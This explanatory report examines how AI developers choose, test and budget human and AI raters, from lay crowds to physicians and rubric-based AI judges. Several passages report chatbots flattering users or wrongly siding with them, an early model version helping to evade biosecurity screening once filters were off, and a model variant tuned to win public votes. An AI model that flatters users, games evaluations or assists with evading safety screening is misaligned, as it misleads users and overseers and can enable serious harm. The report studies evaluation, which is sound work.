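| Quality, AI models with ordinary prompts | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Likeness to the author, AI models with ordinary prompts | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Quality, ChatGPT after extra training on the author's books | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Likeness to the author, ChatGPT after extra training on the author's books | 8.16 | 16.65 |

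With ordinary prompts, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After ChatGPT was trained on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, so the MFA readers' earlier preference wasn't just loyalty to human writers. The researchers attribute much of the change to the disappearance of clichés and other habits of AI prose.

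The MFA readers are the better judges of whether a passage sounds like a particular author, because that depends partly on knowing the author's work. The general readers' 1.06 is what one would expect if many of them hadn't read the author and were guessing.

Writing quality is different because a general reader can't be mistaken about which passage she enjoyed more, and no one will be injured if she overlooks a cliché. The MFA readers have read many more stories, so a phrase that is worn out for them may still be fresh to her. A company that sells stories to the public has no obvious reason to overrule her, although a literary magazine might.

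Her preference could still change with experience, since she read only a few passages and a chatbot's customer may read hundreds. If she notices after thirty stories that they all end with someone looking out of a window at the rain, she may come to agree with the MFA readers. A developer could test this by having general readers read 30 passages from the same model before repeating the original comparison. If they still preferred the AI passages, the disagreement would look like a lasting difference of taste. If they changed their minds, their first ratings would have been poor predictions of what they would enjoy.

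### Warning signs and how to check them

Lay ratings may be unreliable when the important effects of an answer appear later. Someone who rates advice about a quarrel within a minute of getting it can't know whether she will regret following it. The developer can ask her to rate it again after two weeks and compare the two ratings. If some replies fall from 4.5 to 3.2 while others stay at 4, the first ratings favoured the wrong replies. Some people won't answer the second time, so the developer should compare ratings only from people who answered both times, and check whether those who regretted the advice were more likely to drop out.

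To check whether raters miss fluent errors, the developer can take 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, as labelled by people who know the subject, and write a polished and a clumsy version of each. Each rater sees only one version of any answer. If raters approve 80% of the polished wrong answers and 65% of the clumsy right ones, they are mostly rating the prose. The errors should be ones that AI systems have actually made, since invented ones may be too easy to spot.

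It is harder to tell from a single rating whether a rater liked a reply just because it agreed with them, since sometimes the chatbot is right to agree. One way around this is to use a quarrel that both people have described, such as one between a brother and sister. The developer gives the chatbot the two accounts in separate conversations and asks each sibling to rate the reply to their own account. If the chatbot tells each that the other was entirely to blame, and both give it five stars, at least one of them has given full marks to a wrong reply.

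## Assigning each kind of AI behaviour to raters and testing the choice

A developer can usually work out whom to hire for a particular kind of answer by asking five questions in order:

1. What is the rating for? If the developer wants raters to apply its own policy, it needs people who judge as its designers would. If it wants the public to settle the matter, it needs a representative panel. The other four questions apply when it wants what Coyne calls evidence.
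2. Can an outcome check the answer? If a program either runs or crashes, the developer should run it and use raters only for what is left. An outcome that takes a year is no help with today's answers, but it can show which raters have good judgment.
3. Who has had quick feedback on many such judgments, or can look up research by people who have?
4. Who bears the effects? People who have to use an answer, or whom it describes, can report effects on them that nobody else can see.
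5. Do lay raters share the same errors? If their errors differ, the developer can combine cheap ratings. If most people have the same misconception, it has to pay for knowledge.

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if software can check a sum, there is no need to ask how many people would get it wrong.

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in England that she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the boiler, and the developer wants to know whether this is sound advice. The outcome of a court case would be evidence, but it might take a year. Housing advisers have seen what happens to tenants who withhold rent, and know that the landlord can try to evict them over the arrears. Tenants bear the effects of the advice, and can say whether the answer makes clear what to do next. But if most tenants believe that withholding rent is allowed, asking more of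 them won't reveal a legal error. The developer should have housing advisers rate the answer's legal accuracy and tenants rate its usefulness, on separate forms.

Sometimes the party affected by an AI's behaviour is an organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

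The table applies the five questions to ten kinds of behaviour. One answer may involve several of them and need several groups of raters.

| Behaviour | Raters | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Intended users, preferably while doing something with the answer | They don't already know what it is supposed to tell them | They find a wrong answer clear, or misunderstand it without noticing |
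| Tone | People who apply the designers' policy, plus users if the developer wants to know what they like | The product belongs to the company | Users reward flattery |
| Offensiveness | Members of the group described, with outsiders for obvious cases | They know how the group takes an expression | Members disagree, and a small panel hides it |
| Contested public questions | A representative panel that has heard the arguments | The answer depends on values, and the public has to live with it | The panel votes on facts, or has no settled opinion |
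| Everyday factual claims | A crowd with access to sources | People can look the facts up, and many of their errors cancel | A fluent error fools most of the crowd |
| Medical and legal correctness | At least two practitioners in the relevant specialty | They know the research or have seen how similar cases end | They disagree, or overlook what the user will actually do |
| Code | Automatic tests, then programmers who know the software | Tests give quick feedback | Code passes the tests but fails elsewhere or is hard to maintain |
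| Emotional support | The user for comfort, trained counsellors for possible harm, and uninvolved lay people for who was at fault | Each can judge something that the others judge badly | Users and lay raters approve replies that wrongly agree with the user |
| Dangerous technical content | Vetted specialists working under security controls | Lay people can't tell whether the details would work | There are few specialists, and they may misjudge what a novice could do |
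| Research quality | Several researchers in the same narrow area, who rate alone before discussing | They know the earlier work and what tends to fail | They agree on a proposal that turns out badly |

A lay rater can recognise a request that sounds sinister, but cannot tell whether a step in a laboratory procedure would work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of what specialists can find. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's model in the weeks before its release. It needed specialist knowledge to choose requests that mattered, though not to count the refusals. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout,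 so a test of the complete product would have missed the weakness.

### When the experts disagree

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines data from HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether an answer met a particular criterion, about two for each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. If two equally accurate physicians had judged every case and made independent errors, each would have been right about 87% of the time, according to the formula Spencer used for judges and juries.

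But a physician who disagrees with a colleague hasn't necessarily made an error. HealthBench attributes the disagreements partly to differences in specialty, communication style and risk tolerance, and to unclear criteria.

In mental health the problem seems to be much worse. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies on eight factors, using the same instructions and the same **rubric**, a written list of criteria for scoring answers. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, on a measure where 1 means that raters' scores match and 0.40 is a common minimum. They agreed most about ADHD and least about suicide and self-harm, probably because they differed over how much risk to accept and how directive a chatbot should be.

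Another three psychiatrists might agree more closely, but averaging would still be a poor way to handle disagreement. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply a 5 because it opens with a crisis number, and another gives it a 1 because they think the chatbot should first ask what has happened. The average of 3 makes the reply look mediocre, which neither of them believes. It would be better to decide on a policy with psychiatrists' advice, and then ask raters whether each reply follows it.

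An expert's written criteria may not capture how she judges. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals. They had an AI model predict each expert's scores, first using a description of the expert's background and then adding the expert's own account of her criteria. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The experts wrote their accounts after scoring, so they may have misremembered their criteria, and the small model may have used the criteria badly. Still, before relying on cheaper raters to apply an expert's rubric, a developer should check that their scores roughly match the expert's.

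### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are especially hard to rate because nobody has done the work yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about which proposals are better. An AI system wrote 135 proposals in 45 groups of three. Four researchers, from a pool of ten with six months to four years of experience, scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal in total.

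Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% when they counted only strongly confident judgments made after discussion. Discussion explains only part of this increase, because strongly confident judgments had already agreed 59% of the time beforehand. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was just 49%. The 68% figure is also based on only 65 comparisons.

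For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs, compared with 60% for the best AI model, Claude Fable 5. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they put human agreement at 83%. Because all these pairs were clear-cut, a developer shouldn't expect its own reviewers to agree as often on an ordinary batch.

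In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise (23%), or weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently (21%). A short conversation can correct a misreading, and Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their narrower areas of expertise. Neither step will settle how much novelty should count, so the developer should collect separate scores for novelty and feasibility and decide for itself how to combine them.

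Researchers can also agree on a proposal that turns out badly. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried the ideas out, the AI ideas lost their advantage.

In Kanke's own experiment, six AI models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. Other AI systems then tried to run all of them. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. AI systems also judged the experiments' value, so this shows little about human researchers.

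The design is still worth copying. A developer that carries out only the proposals its reviewers like will never learn whether the rejected ones were better. It could instead run 20 small projects, including five that reviewers had rejected. People who haven't seen the original scores should then judge how much the developer learned from each, because a failed prediction can be useful. In Kanke's data, about half of the sound experiments that missed their predicted result still produced informative evidence.

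### What changes when experts replace crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) investigated whether it matters which pool of raters a developer hires. It used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons.

When two raters disagree, the rule for choosing their joint label can affect the result. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, or about 681 items. The two pools chose opposite winners on about 265 items (9.2% of the 2,885), and on the rest of the 681, one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie.

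These items are probably easier than average, so the pools may differ more on the others. Across the whole dataset, the pools named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule for handling splits.

MultiPref has no reference labels, so none of this shows that the experts were right. The differences may not even be due to expertise. Jha also compared two expert pools on another dataset, MT-Bench, whose creators and recruited experts had rated the same answers. The two pools gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 unanimous items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. They differed about as much as experts and crowd workers did.

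Even so, both MultiPref pools ranked the six AI models in the same order, though partly by luck. Many of the differences between the pools cancelled out, because the crowd favoured a model more than the experts did on some items and less on others. Switching pools changed each model's share of wins by less than 3 percentage points. It typically changed the difference between two models by 2.6 points, while the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 11.1 points was therefore almost certain to stay in order, but the pair separated by 0.8 had a 38% chance of swapping.

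A larger ranking would squeeze more models into the same range. If they are evenly spaced, Jha's method gives these results:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The figure for ten models may be too high, because the formula behind the table may exaggerate the risk of a swap. Jha also estimated the risk for the real six-model ranking by repeatedly drawing new samples of items, and again got 28%. But the real gaps between models are uneven, and the formula gives about 60% when we use them. If we reduce the typical change until the formula gives 28% for the real gaps, the chance of a swap among ten evenly spaced models falls to about one in four. For twenty models it is still 98%, so with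 or without this adjustment, a change of raters would probably alter the order of a large ranking.

A swap between two nearly equal models may do no harm, because a customer could reasonably choose either. Differences on individual items matter more when a developer uses the labels one by one. For example, companies often check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The same judge can therefore look better or worse depending on whether the company hired a crowd or experts.

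Jha also expects the differences to affect reward models but didn't test this. Unrelated differences may largely cancel out there too, but a consistent difference, such as one pool's preference for longer answers, would not.

### Checking that raters have the expertise they claim

A pool labelled "expert" may contain few people with the relevant knowledge. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people read Reddit comments containing "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, one particular person, or nobody in particular, as in "ask a plumber what they charge". Hartmann recruited most of them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants.

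| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Declared expertise made essentially no difference. Hartmann suspects that the website's category "English language" was too vague to pick out linguists. The local students did better, although nearly all spoke English as a second language. There were only seven students, so their lead over the crowd workers could be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence against relying on self-declared expertise than for hiring students.

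Some apparent errors also turned out to be useful. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated it as referring to nobody in particular, and their comments persuaded Hartmann to revise the categories. When many raters make the same apparent error, a developer should read their reasons before dropping their ratings.

Even someone with a genuine degree may know too little about the exact topic. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five specialists to assess AI-written reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. When two specialists compared the same pair of reports on a randomly assigned question, they agreed on which was better, or on a tie, 55% of the time. Some later judged reports on questions in or near their own fields. All five also judged reports on questions they had written themselves about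 topics they knew intimately.

The specialists and an AI judge often disagreed about which passages were irrelevant. When Hwang and colleagues asked the specialists to reconsider, they accepted the AI judge's view more often on questions near their fields than on their own topics, where they were more likely to call the disagreement a matter of opinion. The AI judge's overall scores also matched the specialists' preferences better on the less familiar questions (65% compared with 57%), but with 60 and 75 comparisons, this difference could easily be chance. The questions also differed.

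Hwang and colleagues recommend matching the depth of expertise to the purpose. If a developer wants to know how a typical computer scientist would receive a report, someone from a neighbouring field may be a better rater than a leading authority. Checking whether the report misrepresents a debate about one algorithm requires someone who has worked on that algorithm. Such people are expensive. The specialists earned about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, so each comparison cost about $25.

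A developer choosing doctors to rate health answers can check that each has a valid licence, but the licence won't show whether a heart surgeon knows the current advice on childhood eczema. About 20 eczema questions with confirmed answers would identify someone who knows very little about it. Distinguishing between two competent doctors would take many more questions.

### Testing a pool before hiring it

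Suppose a developer wants to test whether lay raters can catch harmful advice about children's medicines. If only 2% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, so it should deliberately collect more. With 60 harmful answers, it can measure a sensitivity of around 75% to within about 11 percentage points. It also needs a similar number of safe answers, or raters could score well by flagging everything. It can label many of the answers using published dosing tables.

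Fifteen lay raters and five pharmacists then judge every answer privately, on the same form. The developer should keep each person's ratings. Jha couldn't use two other well-known datasets to compare pools, because one had a single rater for each conversation and the other contained only combined scores.

Suppose each lay rater catches 70% of the 60 harmful answers. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would catch 78% and a majority of nine 90%. The developer forms many groups of nine from its 15 raters and finds that a typical majority catches only 44 of the 60, or 73%. The raters clearly share most of their mistakes, so a larger crowd won't help much.

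The developer then looks at the 16 harmful answers that the majority missed. In 13 of them, the chatbot had calculated the dose from the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The majority had caught only 2 of the 15 answers with this error, compared with 42 of the other 45 harmful answers, or 93%. The developer can have software check the calculations and keep using lay raters for the rest, though it should first confirm that the 93% rate holds on new answers.

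If the pharmacists also disagree about many of the answers that lay raters got wrong, the labels or the instructions may be at fault. If a single pharmacist catches only 75%, replacing a crowd that catches 73% would cost more and gain very little. The developer should decide what sensitivity and specificity it needs before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the cheaper pool achieves.

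A pool of raters that passes the test can become unsuitable later. A new version of the chatbot may stop confusing pounds with kilograms and start inventing brand names, which the raters have never had to spot. The developer would detect this by mixing a few answers whose correct ratings are already known into each week's work, if it keeps adding mistakes from the latest version.

### A budget for 1,000 health answers

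Suppose a developer has 1,000 chatbot answers to health questions. A clinician's rating costs $10 and a lay rating $2. It could pay two clinicians to rate everything. Or it could have three lay people rate every answer, send the 300 that contain medical claims to two clinicians, and have one clinician check 100 of the others at random. (The prices and numbers are invented.)

| | Clinicians only | Mixed plan |
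|---|---|---|
| Lay ratings | None | 3 × 1,000 × $2 = $6,000 |
| Clinician ratings on the 300 answers with medical claims | 2 × 300 × $10 = $6,000 | 2 × 300 × $10 = $6,000 |
| Clinician ratings on the other 700 answers | 2 × 700 × $10 = $14,000 | 1 × 100 × $10 = $1,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $13,000 |

The mixed plan saves $7,000 and also tests whether ordinary people understand the answers, which the clinicians-only plan can't do. Neither total includes third ratings. If clinicians disagree as often as HealthBench's physicians did, the clinicians-only plan will need a third rating on about 225 answers, for $2,250, and the mixed plan on about 68 of the 300, for $680.

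The cheaper plan is most likely to miss dangerous omissions. Suppose a man says he takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and asks for a healthy breakfast recipe. The chatbot suggests half a grapefruit with yoghurt. The answer contains no medical claim, so it doesn't go to the two clinicians, and all three lay raters like it. But grapefruit can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood to a harmful level. The developer should sort by the user's question as well as the chatbot's answer, and send a clinician anything that mentions a medicine, a symptom or a pregnancy.

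Having an AI judge pick out the incomplete answers would probably not work. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested this on two sets of medical answers that clinicians had labelled. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the AI judges would have scored the complete one higher between 49% and 66% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read the vast majority of all the answers.

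The mixed plan also leaves 600 answers that no clinician sees. Suppose 14 of the 700 answers without medical claims have a serious fault. The random check of 100 will include two of them on average, with an 11% chance of including none. Even if the clinician finds nothing wrong, there could easily be as many as 19 faulty answers among the other 600. She may also overlook a fault, since no colleague checks the same 100 answers, and it would then go uncaught.

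The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to send the other 600 answers to a clinician if the sample contains one serious fault. If 14 of the 700 answers are faulty and the clinician recognises every fault in the sample, there is an 89% chance that the other 600 will be sent. The extra ratings would cost $6,000 and bring the total to $19,000, which is $1,000 less than the clinicians-only plan. Every answer would then have at least one clinician's rating and three lay ratings, but 700 would lack a second clinician's rating.

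## Examining what current AI feedback pipelines assume about competence

Developers rarely publish a plan as specific as the one for those 1,000 health answers. But press reports, raters' own accounts and the developers' papers show much about whom they hire and how they check the work. Every hiring rule reflects a belief about what makes someone a good judge, even if the developer doesn't state it.

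### Two designs from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened the contractors for InstructGPT, about 40 of whom it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

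This test finds people who judge as the researchers do, but not necessarily people who can spot a wrong dose. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip anything that required expertise they lacked, so it relied on them to know the limits of their own knowledge. To save money, it had only one contractor rate most comparisons, so nobody else was likely to notice if that person was overconfident.

The instructions required contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness during training, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. The training job therefore depended more on recognising what a user wanted than on knowing the subject.

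The screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies without testing them, and they agreed 77% of the time. These figures don't measure accuracy, but they provide no evidence that screening produced a more consistent group.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk, chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn, using their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". It picked its regular workers for how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by agreement. It later found that workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa was only about 0.26.

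Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with more checks. But about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and each worked alone, judging the replies in their own conversations. A reward model can average out one worker's quirks, but not a habit that most of the 20 share. For example, workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, but testing a link takes seconds and no expertise, so hiring specialists wouldn't have been the obvious remedy.

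OpenAI's approach is closer to what became normal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard screening criteria.

### The move to specialists

The rule about skipping became more important as chatbots began answering harder questions. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had dropped such a rule for people who rated its Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. The new instructions were to rate the parts of a prompt they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. Google replied that raters also judged style and format, and that their ratings didn't directly affect its algorithms.

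A rating that covers only part of an answer's quality can be useful if a note saying what it covers stays attached. Suppose a rater with no medical training gives an answer about heart drugs 4 out of 5 because it is well organised, and notes that she judged only the organisation. If someone later averages the scores and ignores the notes, her score will be treated as a rating of the medical content.

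In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of the team that rated and wrote training data for its chatbot Grok. Most of those dismissed were generalists, whom xAI calls AI tutors. The company said it would increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

By 2026 there was a busy market for such people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. At that rate, a 15-minute comparison of two legal answers costs $100. Mercor, a start-up that finds professionals for AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

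According to the feature, the work changed because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. To create a similar check for law or marketing, developers began paying professionals to write down in detail what counts as good work.

One of these workers, who uses the pseudonym Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. On her first Mercor project, she and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training. She then scored real conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Katya could judge the English, but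 a learner in Hanoi is a better judge of whether a correction sounds encouraging or rude there. She also worked until she was too tired to continue, and checking her CV would not reveal that.

Hiring raters by profession assumes that credentials identify good judges. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, reputation didn't predict accuracy, which is a reason to test that assumption on the actual rating task.

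### Physicians' rubrics and professional graders

Two of OpenAI's tests show what experts do once a developer has found them. HealthBench, published in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, about 48,000 scoring criteria. GDPval covers 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or planning a factory layout. The paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI recruited its professionals.

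| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who the experts are | 262 physicians | Task writers with at least 4 years' experience in the occupation (14 on average), and further people from the same occupations as graders |
| What they do | Write criteria for a good answer | Set tasks from their own work, then compare unlabelled pieces of finished work |
| Who gives the score | An AI model, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria | The professionals, with an AI grader as a cheaper substitute |
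| Agreement between experts | 55% to 75% | 71% |
| Agreement between the AI grader and experts | 55% to 75% | 66% |

GDPval's task writers also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and show a record of promotion and recognition. A successful career isn't proof of good judgment, but these people are well suited to grading. A senior accountant, for example, regularly compares other accountants' work. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on a typical comparison.

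The gap between the AI grader's 66% and the professionals' 71% is larger than it looks. Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie as half a match with a win or a loss, so a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%. The professionals are 21 points above that floor and the AI grader is 16. The AI grader also agreed less with professionals about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. It was an OpenAI model, and AI models often favour their own answers.

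Hiring different physicians might not raise agreement much on HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. A test writer could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the patient's age or medicines to the question, although missing information explained only about 3% of disagreement overall.

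A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of in advance. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took AI answers to HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. An AI grader then scored both versions with the physicians' criteria. The most common result was a tie. With each tie counted as half a win, the original beat the faulty version in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs from the study, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

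Suppose a physician writes the criterion "tells the patient to see a doctor if the pain lasts a week". An answer can meet it while recommending ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. The physician would notice the dangerous dose at once if she read the answer, but she wrote the criterion before the answer existed. Some researchers now use rubric scores as training rewards, so training would also fail to penalise an error that no criterion covers.

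*HealthBench Professional*, a successor based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, has at least three physicians write and review each rubric over three rounds. Yet in Farrow and colleagues' experiment, its rubrics did little better than chance at separating original answers from faulty ones. They contain about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. This probably explains part of the difference, since more expert attention to each criterion doesn't help if no criterion covers the error.

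Searching for evidence on each claim worked better for the errors that the rubrics missed, catching about 78% of them in a sample of 380 pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, so a clinician would still have a lot of flags to check. Nobody had established how many of the flagged claims were wrong.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, measured how closely two separate groups of physicians agreed when grading AI answers. The groups happened to differ in seniority, with one made up mostly of residents, who are still training in a specialty, and the other mostly of more senior doctors. They agreed substantially across 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, so a good rubric may let junior doctors do much of the grading. But agreement was poor in about 28% of cases for two of the AI models, compared with 5% to 7% for three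 others, so a developer that tests its raters on one model's answers should test them again on the next model's.

Artificial Analysis has built its own version of GDPval. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first release used a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The second, released in June 2026, sets the professionals' work at about 1,000 points and scores AI models relative to it. An AI judge that can't recognise good accounting may still wrongly score a model above or below the professionals.

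### Ratings and votes from the public

Anyone who clicks the thumbs-up button in a chatbot is a rater. The developer doesn't choose or test these people, and assumes that they know whether an answer helped. Lambert mentions that researchers have asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answer, because separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy. Thumbs ratings don't separate them, since users rate replies to their own questions.

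Few users rate replies, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 people receive similar replies, 900 are satisfied and 1% of those click thumbs-up. The other 100 are annoyed, and 10% of them click thumbs-down. The developer receives 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, although 90% of the users were satisfied. Such ratings can still have a large effect on a model, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

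Arena's rankings rest on the assumption that enough votes will put the anonymous models in a sensible order, whoever casts them. In 2024 the site's founders checked some of the votes against the choices of two experts, graduate students who looked up the facts in each answer. The votes matched an expert's choice about 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts matched each other 79% to 90%. Those comparisons set GPT-4 Turbo against much weaker models, so voters may find it harder to choose between today's best models.

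Public voting has changed what companies build. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adjusted for conversation reached second place in Arena's public vote. The version Meta released came 32nd. Voters may have judged both versions honestly, but they were rewarding a style that Meta could add for the contest. Arena has since tightened its rules, and it adjusts its rankings for the length and formatting of answers. These adjustments remove two known biases but can't show whether voters noticed a false statement.

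Other projects ask the public about rules instead of individual answers. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers combined the popular statements into a set of principles and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to those it used for its Claude models, and credited this research.

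OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 about its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. They mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

Both projects asked members of the public how they think a chatbot should behave, which is a question they can reasonably answer. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence but had no authority.

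### When an AI system does the rating

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, an AI model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, such as one about avoiding harm, and these choices then train the reward model. In the original experiment, the model's choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, while people still rated helpfulness. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

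The people who write the principles now need some of the competence that raters needed before, and how much they need depends on the wording. "Prefer the answer that is medically safer" relies on the AI rater to know which drugs interact. "If the user takes warfarin, prefer the answer that warns against ibuprofen" requires the writer to know about the interaction, and the AI rater only has to recognise a warning. This second principle also doesn't cover a patient who takes simvastatin and asks about grapefruit.

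Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on pairs of correct and false medical answers. The results depended heavily on which AI model did the grading when the rubric was general, but less so when it was detailed. On the hardest errors, a detailed rubric favoured the correct answer 79% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 66% when the researchers removed the criteria that mentioned specific medical facts.

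Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. That may well work better in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes Claude's behaviour depend more on the model's judgment, and therefore on the people who test it.

The people whose judgments are used to check an AI rater need to know the subject. A developer that measures its AI rater by agreement with crowd workers may approve one that shares the crowd's mistakes. The AI judges tested on MultiPref agreed more with the crowd than with experts. A better check would include answers with known faults, labelled by people who understand those faults. AI rating can greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed, but a mistake in the few that remain then affects far more answers.

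### The duty of competence in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already has a rule about competent human judgment, though companies don't have to follow it yet. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan.

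These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for most such uses to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendments did not change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

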